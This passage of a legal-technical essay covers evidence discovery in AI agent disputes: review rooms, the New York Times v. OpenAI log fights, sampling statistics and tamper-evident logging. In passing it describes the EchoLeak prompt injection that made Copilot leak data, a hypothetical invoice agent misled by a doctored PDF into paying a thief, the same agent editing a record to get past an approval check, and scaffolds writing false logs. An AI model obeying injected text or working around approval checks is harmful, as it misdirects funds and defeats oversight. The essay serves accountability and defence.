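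Other company records can be more useful than the code. In *Firmware Forensics*, Barr advises litigants to ask for the developer's running list of problems its staff have noticed. According to Barr's slides, Toyota had no bug-tracking system. The wholesaler should ask the developer whether its agents have paid other thieves and, if so, what its engineers did about it.

The review-room order in the federal lawsuits over Toyota's alleged defect, which were separate from *Bookout*, addresses several of Schulman's complaints. A law journal reprinted Judge James Selna's March 2011 order, with heavy redactions, as *Case Protective Order* (2018). The order put a neutral system administrator in charge of the computers and required the security guards to come from a different company. The room opened for two shifts on weekdays and one on Sundays. Reviewers could have the administrator install analysis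 tools on five business days' notice, unless Toyota objected. They took notes in bound notebooks with numbered pages, and Toyota had no right to see their work product. Selna's definition of source code also included executable programs and the files engineers use to build them, so reviewers could request those too.

### When there is too much to read

TikTok once proposed a source-code review as an alternative to a forced sale. Under a draft agreement with the US government, the technology company Oracle would have inspected TikTok's code for signs of Chinese interference, with 180 days for its initial review. TikTok said in a court petition, quoted by CBS News, that the platform has "millions of lines of software code".

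Barr's CV on the expert directory JurisPro also puts the Toyota code at "millions of lines", and his seven engineers needed about three times as long. Oracle could have assigned far more people, and TikTok argued that standard industry methods would speed up the work. But Toyota's code was for cars already on the road, while ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, would have kept changing TikTok's code throughout the review, and each update would have needed its own review.

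According to the D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court that upheld the law requiring the sale, government officials held long technical discussions with Oracle and did not believe that its review would be adequate, despite "Oracle's considerable resources". They also believed that China could exert influence through the platform's commercial features even if Oracle verified every line of code. The judges left the question of whether Oracle could have reviewed the code adequately to the government, as a national-security judgment.

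The officials' second point applies strongly to AI agents. Even if a scaffold is small enough for two experts to read in a week and every line of it is correct, the agent can still send money to a thief because the model drew the wrong conclusion from a PDF.

### What a room for agents would need

Some of the wholesaler's questions suit an ordinary review room, and others require running the agent:

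| Material | What an expert can learn by reading | What takes a test run |
|---|---|---|
| Approval check in the scaffold | Whether it compares account numbers | Whether the agent can get around it |
| Permissions | Whether the agent could edit a supplier's record without a manager | How often it does so |
| Filter and monitoring rules | Which PDFs should trigger an alert | Whether the thief's PDF does |
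| System prompt | What the developer told the agent to do | Whether the agent obeys |
| Weights | Almost nothing | How the model responds to the invoice |

The weights are billions of numbers, so reviewers can't read them to find an instruction such as "trust new bank details." Running the agent is the only practical way to find out how it behaves. The Toyota engineers also needed test drives to confirm what they had read. Section 9 gives reviewers no right to run anything, and Schulman's case list includes a 2011 dispute, *Kelora v. Target*, over whether an expert could compile the code into a program that runs. An order for an agent case should therefore expressly grant the right to run the agent.

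Testing takes a lot of computing power because the same agent may treat the same invoice differently each time. Suppose it pays a doctored invoice one time in twenty. The expert would need about 60 tests of that invoice for a 95 percent chance of seeing the flaw at least once. Testing fifty invoices that thoroughly takes 3,000 runs. At two minutes a run, one machine would need 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of eight-hour days. The order should let tests run overnight or require enough machines to finish sooner.

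The room also needs a safe copy of the systems the agent worked with. The expert cannot let the agent send real payments, so the developer should supply a simulated mailbox, ledger and bank that return the same results the real ones did on the day of the theft. The expert also needs the same model version and settings, and some assurance that the code in the room matches the code that made the payment.

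Many scaffolds will not work under the offline rule because they send each request over a network to a model on another company's servers. The developer could bring the model into the room, but then the room would have to protect the weights as well as the code. Alternatively, the order could allow only a connection from the room to the model. That would be cheaper, but whoever runs the model could record every test invoice. A neutral administrator like Selna's could control the connection and keep its records from the developer until the expert has finished.

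Finally, the expert has to be able to take results out of the room. If a court treated test results the way it treated Apple's lists of differences, the expert could run 3,000 tests and bring out only handwritten notes. A better rule would let the expert immediately take out a table showing each run's number and whether the agent paid. Reasoning text and code would stay behind until the administrator had checked them for secrets. The developer should not do this check, because it would see the expert's findings before the wholesaler's lawyers did.

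### Using AI to read the code

Since 2025, courts have been deciding how far reviewers may use AI models to search the other side's material. Most published disputes concern confidential documents in general, but the restrictions at issue would usually cover source code too.

A federal court in Minnesota took the strictest approach in July 2025. According to the law firm Fredrikson, the court's order in *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council* bars the parties from putting confidential data into any generative AI platform, with no exception for secure business versions. Law360's *4 Emerging Approaches to AI Protective Order Language* criticises the ban for ignoring the difference between a consumer chatbot that keeps what users type and a closed system whose supplier promises not to keep it. The plaintiff, Michael Fiorito, represented himself, so he had no law firm's staff or software to help him.

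Two rulings in March 2026 focused on public AI tools. In *Jeffries v. Harcros*, the parties had already agreed to keep confidential documents out of these tools. The court extended the ban to everything produced in discovery, over one side's objection (Boehning and Toal, 2026, *Court Extends Protective Order's AI Restrictions to All Discovery Materials*). Bloomberg Government's *Judges' Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* lists the court's reasons: data may be impossible to retrieve once a model has trained on it, and without a contract the parties cannot be sure where the data will end up.

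In the other ruling, *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (District of Colorado, 2026), the judge settled the dispute over AI tools when both sides already appeared to be using AI. The judge barred the parties from using mainstream tools such as standard ChatGPT on confidential information but, according to the National Law Review, left them free to use AI in other ways. The judge also warned against labelling too much material confidential, because each label now limits the tools the other side can use. A developer that labels a whole agent log "Confidential" could force a poorer opponent to read it manually.

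Most of these worries disappear in an offline review room, because cloud chatbots do not work there and a model installed on the room's computer cannot send the code anywhere. The reviewers would still need permission to install the model. Under terms like Selna's, they could name the model and its version, give five business days' notice, and let the administrator load it and erase its stored conversations at the end.

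The expert should still check the model's findings by hand, because the log of the disputed payment contains the thief's PDF. The PDF's wording has already misled one AI model and could mislead the reviewing model too.

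## Preserving, sampling and redacting logs: the ChatGPT case

Source code stays the same until someone edits it, so it can be kept in a review room until an expert arrives. But logs accumulate by the billion, are deleted on a schedule and contain a lot of other people's confidential information. The biggest court dispute over AI logs so far concerns ChatGPT, in a copyright case in Manhattan federal court.

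The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training AI models on its articles without permission. As Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, a dozen similar suits joined it in Judge Sidney Stein's court in April 2025. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles discovery. The Times and the other publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs, want the training data to find out what OpenAI copied and ChatGPT's logs to find out how often the chatbot repeats their articles to users. Most of the public record is filings by one side or the other, and the judges have ruled on only part of it.

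### The sandbox

In September 2024 OpenAI told Wang that it had no efficient tools for searching its training data and that a search would take either side a very long time. It offered the publishers a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where their experts could search the data on OpenAI's laptops. According to Futurism, the terms OpenAI gave a group of authors in a parallel case that year closely resembled those of a source-code review room. The computer was offline, visitors were logged, and reviewers could take notes but not make copies.

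In a later motion for sanctions, the publishers say the work was disrupted nearly a dozen times in the first week (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI refused to install some of the software they had sent in advance and shut down searches that were already running. In November 2024, they say, OpenAI's engineers erased all the publishers' programs and search results from one of the virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a larger one).

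OpenAI gives a different account of the erased machine in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. It says that the Times asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that this change wiped the folder structure of a temporary drive where the Times had wrongly stored its searches. OpenAI maintains that no actual data was lost and that the Times only had to run the searches again.

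On either account, the publishers had to repeat work because OpenAI, their opponent, administered the computers that stored it. The Toyota order avoided this problem by putting a neutral administrator in charge. A nightly backup that only the reviewers could open would also have helped, and it would have shown what was lost. The publishers spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

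### The preservation order

Meanwhile, OpenAI was deleting ChatGPT logs. In January 2025 the publishers asked for an order requiring it to keep them all. Wang refused such "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it still had not told her whether it would keep those chats without an order, or how large a "fraction" of chats was already gone.

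Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user or a privacy law called for deletion. The law firm Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* explains that the concern was partly that a sample of the surviving chats would be biased, because people who delete chats may differ from people who keep them. For instance, someone who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be more inclined to delete the chat.

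The order was very broad and overrode the choices of people outside the case. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the publishers' request "inappropriate" and said the company would appeal. In October the court approved a compromise. According to Duane Morris, OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended as of 26 September 2025, but the company had to retain the chats it had already set aside. OpenAI accuses the Times of secretly deleting records of Times staff's use of OpenAI's models, and says that nobody disputed this in court.

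A narrower order could have answered the question about bias. Suppose users delete a billion chats while a case is running, and the company keeps a random 1% of them, or 10 million. Even if only one chat in 100,000 were relevant, the sample would contain about 100 relevant chats, enough to tell whether deleted chats were twice as likely as surviving ones to reproduce an article. The company would still delete the other 990 million, as their users wanted. Another option, which the publishers suggested, was for OpenAI to search each month's logs for their articles before deleting anything. OpenAI replied that it did not have the technology, a claim the publishers now say was false.

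Preserved logs may still be hard to search. In its first objection to producing the logs, OpenAI (2025) explained that it compresses chats before putting them in long-term storage, which leaves only a little metadata, such as the date of the chat, searchable. To find every chat that mentions the Times, OpenAI would have to decompress billions of them. The publishers say OpenAI has compressed logs at least 24 times since the Times sued, tens of billions of logs in all, and they treat this as a way of putting evidence out of reach. OpenAI presents it as normal storage for a service with hundreds of millions of chats a month. A preservation order for agent logs should therefore require the records to stay searchable.

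### 20 million or 120 million

Neither side expected to search everything, so they negotiated over a sample. In May 2025 the publishers proposed a method that would have covered more than 1.4 billion chats. OpenAI offered 20 million in June. In July the publishers asked the court for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected that the cost rises with every additional record. The publishers then accepted 20 million as a start and reserved the right to ask for more.

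The publishers and their expert estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of chats were relevant, and OpenAI cited those figures to show how much irrelevant material the publishers were demanding. At 0.001 percent, a sample of 20 million chats would contain only about 200 relevant ones, and a sample of 120 million would contain about 1,200.

The precision of the estimate depends on those small numbers. In a random sample, the number of relevant chats typically varies by about the square root of the expected number, and 95 percent of samples fall within 1.96 times that square root. The square root of 200 is about 14, so the margin is 28 chats, or 14 percent. For 1,200 chats, the margin is 68, or about 6 percent. Six times as many logs therefore cut the percentage error by a factor of only about 2.4. The tens of billions of chats outside the sample barely affect this calculation.

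| Expected number of relevant chats (95% margin) | Sample of 20 million | Sample of 120 million |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample, at 0.001% prevalence | 200 (±14%) | 1,200 (±6%) |
| Whole sample, at 0.006% prevalence | 1,200 (±6%) | 7,200 (±2%) |
| One month of 24, at 0.001% prevalence | 8 (±68%) | 50 (±28%) |

The smaller sample is large enough to estimate the overall rate, but dividing it up leaves few relevant chats in each part. With about eight expected a month, chance alone could produce anything from 3 to 14. This would make it hard to detect the effect of the filter OpenAI added at some point to stop ChatGPT from reciting protected text. If the filter halved the rate from one month to the next, the count would fall from about eight to four in the smaller sample, which happens fairly often by chance, and from 50 to 25 in the larger one, which rarely does.

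The publishers could avoid this problem by pooling a year of chats on each side of the change, since a fall from 100 to 50 is clear even in the smaller sample. But a publisher whose articles account for a tenth of the relevant chats would have only 20 of them, with a margin of error of 44 percent, even before dividing them by month. The parties should decide which comparisons they need before they negotiate the total.

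### What de-identification leaves behind

In August 2025 the publishers picked nearly 20 million chats from a list of metadata that OpenAI had given them months earlier, and OpenAI began to retrieve and de-identify them. In October the two sides disagreed over how much of the sample OpenAI should hand over. OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the chats that matched. The publishers wanted the whole sample and said OpenAI had gone back on an agreement, but OpenAI said there had been no such agreement.

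On 7 November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, which she considered appropriate whether or not the parties had agreed to it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that she faulted OpenAI for not explaining why users would be at risk despite the protective order. She refused to reconsider in early December (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026.

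OpenAI lost, but its privacy argument deserves attention. ChatGPT's users had no say in the case, and OpenAI (2025) pointed out in its updated brief to Stein that its de-identification process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers but leaves in other private material, such as medical details, confidential source code or a trading strategy. Removing names also does not always hide who a person is. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them. OpenAI also noted that the Times had so far successfully refused to hand over its own staff's chats, on the grounds that they contained the same kind of sensitive content.

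As an alternative, OpenAI proposed finding relevant chats with search terms and n-gram matching, which looks for strings of words that also appear in the publishers' articles. To study how people use ChatGPT in general, the parties would use classifiers, programs that sort chats into categories without anyone having to read them.

*Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025), from the technology blog Techdirt, is harsher about de-identification and calls "anonymized data" a "gibberish term". It cites researchers who re-identified people in New York taxi records and Netflix viewing histories. It also reproduces a chat, published by the Washington Post with the names blacked out, in which a woman asks for help because her husband is threatening her and planning to leave for Kuwait. Anyone who knows the family would probably recognise her. Techdirt estimates that at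 least 100 lawyers would have access to the sample. It also considers it contradictory to order that chats be produced "in whole" and thoroughly de-identified, because the text of a chat often identifies the person.

In a November 2025 letter to Wang, News Plaintiffs (2025) dismissed OpenAI's concern for users as "simply a pretext". Wang accepted that users' privacy interests were sincere but thought three safeguards together were enough: the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the de-identification and the protective order.

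National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) sets out Stein's reasons for agreeing. OpenAI had relied mainly on an appeals court decision that blocked the wholesale disclosure of thousands of wiretapped conversations. Stein found the privacy interest weaker here because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily typed their words into OpenAI's service and nobody questioned OpenAI's right to keep the logs. He also found no authority requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. Chats unrelated to the publishers were still relevant because OpenAI's fair-use defence relies partly on the other things people do with ChatGPT. If a developer defends itself by citing the millions of runs in which its agent behaved well, a court could likewise find the logs of those runs relevant.

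There is also a practical reason to give the requester the whole sample. The National Law Review notes that a company that runs the search controls the tools and the matching rules, so the requester can't check what it missed. N-gram matching, for example, finds copied sentences but can overlook a close paraphrase. This argument is much stronger if the company might be hiding something.

The publishers could search the full sample without a hundred lawyers reading it. Their expert could run any search on a locked computer and take out only the counts and the matching chats, and someone other than OpenAI would keep a record of the searches. The actual arrangement has some similar limits, since OpenAI says it set access controls to stop the Times from copying or printing chats that are not directly relevant.

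The critics' comparison with AOL is also imperfect, because AOL published its data, whereas a lawyer who tried to identify a ChatGPT user would risk punishment for contempt. Lawyers can still leak confidential material by accident, as Samsung's did when they emailed a link to an insufficiently redacted report. On balance the judges' decision seems defensible, though probably more because of the limits on who may see and copy the chats than because of de-identification.

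### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. At a hearing a month later, Wang mentioned a figure of 15.4 million logs, which works out at more than 1,200 redactions per log. She called the data "unusable", according to the transcript quoted in the publishers' motion. OpenAI said it had "augmented" its usual tool and described the redactions as "intentionally robust". It delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the end of fact discovery. The publishers complain that even this version often hides their own names and web addresses, which they need in order to search it.

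An inspected company might redact evidence on purpose, but a well-meaning company could also do so by accident. A redaction tool can leave in private details or take out evidence, and tuning it to avoid one error usually produces more of the other. For example, a tool that masks every name to protect privacy will also mask "New York Times".

A pilot would have caught this quickly, because the average log had more than a thousand redactions and anyone who opened ten logs would have noticed. A proper pilot would also count how many private details the tool misses and how many article passages it wrongly removes. The parties could write a few hundred artificial chats containing invented names and phone numbers, along with passages from real articles, and run the tool on them.

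If the tool catches all 300 planted details, its true miss rate is probably below 1 percent (with 95 percent confidence). But if each of the 20 million chats contained one private detail, a 1 percent miss rate would leave 200,000 details exposed, so a good pilot result does not remove the need for a protective order.

### The logs OpenAI already had

In late January 2026 the publishers questioned Vincent Monaco, the employee OpenAI had chosen to testify on its behalf about ChatGPT's logs. Three days later they asked Wang to order OpenAI to produce 78 million more chat logs. On 9 March she ordered OpenAI to hand over two collections of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, and to agree with the publishers on how to de-identify them. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright cases, quotes her finding that Monaco was "not sufficiently or properly prepared". She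 also found that OpenAI's pattern of objections, and the answers that resulted, had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning.

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) adds that Wang put off a decision on sanctions, and that the 88 million chats date from before OpenAI introduced its filter. The chats should therefore show what ChatGPT did without the filter. But the publishers say these chats contain no examples of ChatGPT fetching an article from the web to answer a question. For such examples, the publishers still depend mainly on the sample of 20 million.

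OpenAI had resisted by calling the collections incomplete and unrepresentative. It had a point, at least statistically, because chats that a company gathers for its own purposes are not a random sample, however many there are. Such a collection can prove that something happened but is a poor basis for estimating how often it happens.

The publishers say OpenAI told them in May 2026 that the 78 million chats had been on one of the sandbox machines since April 2025. They argue that OpenAI either did not know what it had produced or had hidden it there. A plain description of each dataset on the machine would have ruled out both possibilities and avoided months of argument.

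The publishers questioned Monaco again in April, and on 9 July they filed their motion for sanctions. They want Stein's court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats, treat it as proved that ChatGPT's logs show "substantial and systematic" use of their articles, tell the jury so, and make OpenAI pay their costs. Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the Daily News, accuses OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*).

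OpenAI answered the publishers' sanctions motion in mid-August. It says the publishers want an "end run around proving their case", and that it has spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on production (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). It also says the motion relies on routine discovery practices and mischaracterises events (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).

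| Dispute | What the judges have said | What the publishers allege | What OpenAI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether OpenAI could search its logs | No finding that OpenAI misled the court | An internal project called Giraffe had built search tools before the Times sued, and OpenAI hid them for two years | Giraffe was an attempt to answer a different, though closely related, question |
| Deletion after the May 2025 order | Wang spoke in February 2026 of an "ongoing issue" about compliance | OpenAI took no steps to comply, and lost over a million chats chosen for the sample | The motion mischaracterises events |
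| The supposed agreement to produce all 20 million | Production was appropriate either way; Wang wrote that neither likely explanation for de-identifying them all "bode well for OpenAI" | OpenAI broke the agreement | It never agreed, and it always de-identifies chats before analysing them |

No ruling on the motion was publicly known by late November 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that OpenAI expanded its public list of filings at the end of October. The list includes several of the company's successes from this year but nothing on sanctions. OpenAI chooses what to list, but it is unlikely to have left out a win on sanctions. Hendrix reports that Stein is also still considering whether to decide the fair-use question without a trial, aided by 56 briefs from outsiders.

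### Why a bigger sample can't fix replaced logs

The most important allegation for the design of future inspections is that OpenAI replaced some of the chats the publishers had picked. The publishers say it replaced over a million, or 5 percent, because they had since been deleted, and another 731,402 because of a "processing error". They round the total up to 10 percent in their motion, but the two figures add up to about 9 percent. The publishers also say the replacements left too few chats in which ChatGPT fetched articles from the web.

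If the missing chats were like the rest, replacing them would not bias the sample. If they were twice as likely as the average chat to be relevant, the missing 9 percent would contain 18 percent of the relevant chats, and the remaining 91 percent would contain 82 percent. The rate among surviving chats would then be 0.82 ÷ 0.91, or about 90 percent of the true rate. Since the replacements also come from the surviving chats, the full sample would have that lower rate too.

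In a sample of 20 million chats, the publishers would expect to count 180 relevant ones instead of 200. The 95 percent range around 180 runs from about 154 to 207, so it still includes the correct count. With 120 million chats and the same share replaced, they would expect to count 1,081 instead of 1,200, with a range from about 1,017 to 1,146. The larger sample's count is off by the same 10 percent, but its proportionally narrower range excludes the correct count, so everyone would be more confident in a wrong number.

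The problem is worse when relevant logs are rare. Suppose 0.001 percent of the 18.3 million surviving chats are relevant, or about 183, and the 1.7 million missing chats were ten times as likely to be relevant. The missing chats would then have included about 170 relevant ones, nearly as many as the surviving chats. An inspector can't rule this out by studying the surviving chats, so they have to find out why the others went missing and whether the reason is related to their content. Random disk failure would not be a concern, but users deleting embarrassing chats or software failing on long records would be.

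### A procedure for agent logs

The wholesaler needs the log of one payment, but it will also want to know whether the same developer's agents have paid other thieves. That means looking through other customers' runs, where most of the trouble in the ChatGPT case could recur. The parties could avoid much of it by working in this order:

1. Freeze the records. The developer stops deleting the wholesaler's own runs and all runs in a stated period in which an agent changed a supplier's bank details. It keeps them searchable. For the rest, it keeps a random fraction of whatever it would have deleted.

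2. List them. The developer gives the wholesaler one line for each run, with its date, length, model version, the tools it used and whether an alert fired, but none of its content. Runs that the developer has already deleted stay on the list, with the reason, wherever some trace of them survives.

3. Commit to the list. The developer publishes a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that would expose any later change, before it knows which runs the wholesaler will choose.

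4. Let the wholesaler draw the sample. Its expert picks the runs with random numbers generated after the commitment and keeps a record of the method, so that anyone can repeat the draw. The developer copies the chosen runs that same week. The ChatGPT publishers chose from a list that was already months old, and months more passed before delivery.

5. Test redaction on a pilot. Both sides look at a few hundred redacted runs, including artificial ones with planted details, and agree on a setting before the tool touches the rest.

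6. Keep replacements visible. A missing run keeps its place in the sample, marked with the reason. Replacements come from a reserve list that the wholesaler drew in advance, in a fixed order, and carry a label. The expert can then calculate every result with and without them.

The list also helps with the replacements. If 20% of the missing runs edited bank details but only 1% of the delivered runs did, the expert knows the sample is skewed and roughly in which direction. Giving more weight to delivered runs that resemble the missing ones can correct part of the error, but only for features on the list.

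This procedure would burden a cooperative developer little more than the disputes it avoids. A dishonest developer could still omit runs when first making the list. The commitment proves only that the list has not changed since the developer committed to it, so the expert needs some outside count to check it against, such as the number of runs the developer billed to customers.

### When one record has hundreds of steps

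A typical chat is a handful of questions and answers, but an agent's run may have hundreds of steps. A sample of agent logs should consist of whole runs, because a payment order at step 212 makes little sense without the PDF the agent read at step 9.

Sampling whole runs provides less information than sampling the same number of independent steps, because steps in the same run resemble one another. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of steps by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of steps in each run and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For 1,000 runs of 50 steps each, with ρ at 0.1, the divisor is 5.9, so the 50,000 steps provide about as much information as 8,500 independent ones.

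Agent logs also have an advantage over chats because each tool call leaves a structured record, which software can search without going through anyone's correspondence. Suppose the developer has 2 million invoice runs, and the agent changed a supplier's bank details in one of every thousand. A random sample of 20,000 runs would contain only about 20 with such a change. A search of the tool-call records can find all 2,000, and the expert can examine every one.

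That works only if the list records the changes reliably, so the expert should also test a random sample of the runs it left out. If a sample of 3,000 contains no change of bank details, the rate among all the omitted runs is probably below 0.1 percent. But with nearly 2 million omitted runs, that could still mean almost 2,000 missed changes, about as many as were found using the list. Testing 30,000 runs with the same result would lower that limit to about 200. Software can do most of this checking, so the larger sample is practical.

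Redaction has to preserve the connections between steps. If the tool replaces every account number with the same black bar, the expert can't see that the number in the PDF differs from the one on file. The tool can instead use consistent stand-ins, so that the old account becomes "Account A" everywhere in the run and the new one becomes "Account B". In other customers' runs, the expert would then see that the agent switched from A to B and paid B, without learning either number. Only the disputed run would keep the real numbers.

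The longer a run is, the more the expert learns about a stand-in such as "Supplier A": what it sells, when it invoices and which town it ships from. Someone in the trade might soon guess its name. The developer could reduce this risk by using new stand-ins for each run, so that nobody can follow one supplier across thousands of them. But to find out whether the same thief tricked several customers, the expert has to know whether "Account B" in one run is the same account as one in another. Whoever holds the original account numbers could privately compare the accounts that received money after a change and report only which ones match.

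## Making agent logs complete and hard to alter

Sampling and redaction can only work with what an agent's software recorded. If the log of the wholesaler's payment left out the destination account, a court order could not restore it. The wholesaler would also have little reason to trust the log if the developer could secretly edit it after the theft.

### What a log should contain

Investigators have no agreed list of log fields to request, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still "nascent". The EchoLeak flaw of 2025 illustrates which records they may need. An email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data, until researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public advisories don't show whether Copilot failed to recognise the instructions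 as malicious or recognised them and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning text.

For the wholesaler's payment, a stranger trying to reconstruct the run would need at least these fields:

| Field | What to keep | What is unclear without it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions and settings | Exact model, scaffold and tool versions, and the random seed | Whether a rerun tests the same agent |
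| Instructions | The system prompt and the wholesaler's wording, in full | Whether the agent broke a rule or never had one |
| Permissions | The tools available, the login behind each, and who granted it | Whether the agent was supposed to be able to edit suppliers' records |
| Tool calls | Every detail of the request, including the account number | Whether the agent chose the thief's account or other software substituted it |
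| Tool results | The PDF exactly as it arrived | Whether the agent misread the invoice |
| Failed and blocked steps | Errors, refusals and retries | Whether the agent worked around the approval check |
| Sub-agents | Which agent started which, and what it passed on | Which agent first accepted the new account |
| Human approvals | Who approved, when, and what their screen displayed | Whether a manager saw the new account number |
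| Times and identifiers | A time and number for each step, and a reference that the bank also records | Which entry belongs to which payment |

Existing tools often omit failed steps. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to send an email, fails a policy check, rewrites the email and tries again. The wholesaler's agent might similarly have tried to pay the new account, failed the approval check, and edited the supplier's record to get past it. A log of only the successful steps would show an edit followed by a payment, which looks routine.

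Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field the log never records, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many other events the log contains. Without account numbers, for example, nobody can tell from the log whether the payment needed a manager's approval.

The delay from logging is too short to justify keeping an incomplete log. In the same paper's tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Storage and privacy are more serious concerns. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where agents do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions.

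### Hashes, chains and trees

The fingerprint in a commitment is usually a hash, a short string that a hash function computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one digit in the file gives a completely different hash. In practice, the only way to recover a file from its hash is to guess the contents and check whether they give the same hash.

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone altered the PDF at step 9, its hash would no longer match the one stored at step 10. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, uses a hash chain and numbers the entries. Its checking program recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break.

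But a developer that controls the whole log could alter step 9 and recompute every later hash within moments, and the new chain would pass the check. Someone outside the company therefore needs a copy of the latest hash from before the change.

A single chain is also awkward when it covers many customers, because the wholesaler's expert would have to follow it through other customers' later entries. A Merkle tree avoids this. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, the software hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one hash, the root, remains.

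Suppose the developer's agents finish eight runs in an hour, and the wholesaler's payment is run 6. The steps within each run form a chain, and the hash of the whole run goes into the bottom row of the tree:

```
                     root
             /                 \
         h1234                 h5678
        /     \               /     \
     h12       h34         h56       h78
    /   \     /   \       /   \     /   \
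   h1   h2   h3   h4     h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The developer lodges the root with an outsider. Months later, it gives the wholesaler's expert the full record of run 6 and three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. The expert then does four things:

1. Hash the record of run 6 to get h6.
2. Hash h5 and h6 together to get h56.
3. Hash h56 and h78 together to get h5678.
4. Hash h1234 and h5678 together, and compare the result with the root the outsider holds.

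If the two roots match, run 6 was in the tree when the developer lodged the root, and nobody has changed it since. This is called an inclusion proof. The expert sees none of the other seven runs, only hashes derived from them. However, h5 is the hash of a single stranger's run, so if that run were short and predictable, the expert could guess its contents and check the guess against h5. Adding a long random number to each run before hashing prevents this.

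The proof stays short as the log grows. A tree of 2 million runs needs 21 hashes instead of three, and *Right to History* (2026) cites a proof size of 3 KB for a log of 80 million events.

A consistency proof shows that a later tree still contains everything in an earlier one. Suppose the developer also lodged a root after run 6, made by hashing h1234 and h56 together. Given h1234, h56 and h78, the expert can rebuild the old root from the first two and the new root from all three. If both match the lodged copies, the first six runs are identical in both trees. If the developer had replaced run 6 after lodging the old root, it could not produce hashes that match both roots.

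The same method works inside a run. In aiAuthZ, the chain covers hashes of the contents, so it still passes its check after an operator permanently erases old contents. The wholesaler's developer could withhold a bystander's email and prove that the rest of the run is unaltered. With a design like this, OpenAI could have erased the ChatGPT conversations that users deleted and still kept a countable entry for each one.

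### Who holds the root

These techniques are decades old. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces them from Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents to Certificate Transparency, the public logs that record websites' security certificates. A developer could deposit its roots with a time-stamping service or a public log of this kind. A regulator, an insurer or the customers could also hold copies. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log under the operator's control still requires everyone to trust the operator, so a second database inside the company would not be enough.

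Crosby and Wallach explain in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that the protection covers only events logged before the logger turns dishonest, so the timing matters. The wholesaler discovered the theft after three weeks. With hourly roots, the developer would have lodged about 500 by then, and it could not have known which run to alter. A developer whose own alarm fired during the payment would have up to an hour to alter the log before the next root. To shorten that window, the developer could lodge a separate root for each run that moves money as soon as the run finishes.

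A dishonest developer could also keep two versions of the tree and give different outsiders different roots. The outsiders can catch this by comparing the roots they receive, or by insisting that the developer publish all roots in one public place.

### A valid chain can hold a false log

None of this proves that the log was complete or true when the software wrote it. The design in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its goals and protects only the events that reach the recorder.

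Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, used aider, a coding agent, to show that a log can pass a hash-chain check even when its entries were false from the start. They gave aider's scaffold a hash chain over its own log and made the scaffold write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs the scaffold left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

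Logs also lose content by accident. The scaffold of SWE-agent, another coding agent, rejected replies that contained several tool calls and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. In one set of runs, this problem or a similar one left tool calls missing from 19 of 28 logs. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

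Careful readers often miss alterations to logs. In one study, researchers made one well-disguised change to each of 115 logs. The best of three AI reviewers flagged 49 percent of the altered logs and 5 percent of the originals. Human readers, judging by majority vote, flagged 37 percent of the altered logs and 10 percent of the originals.

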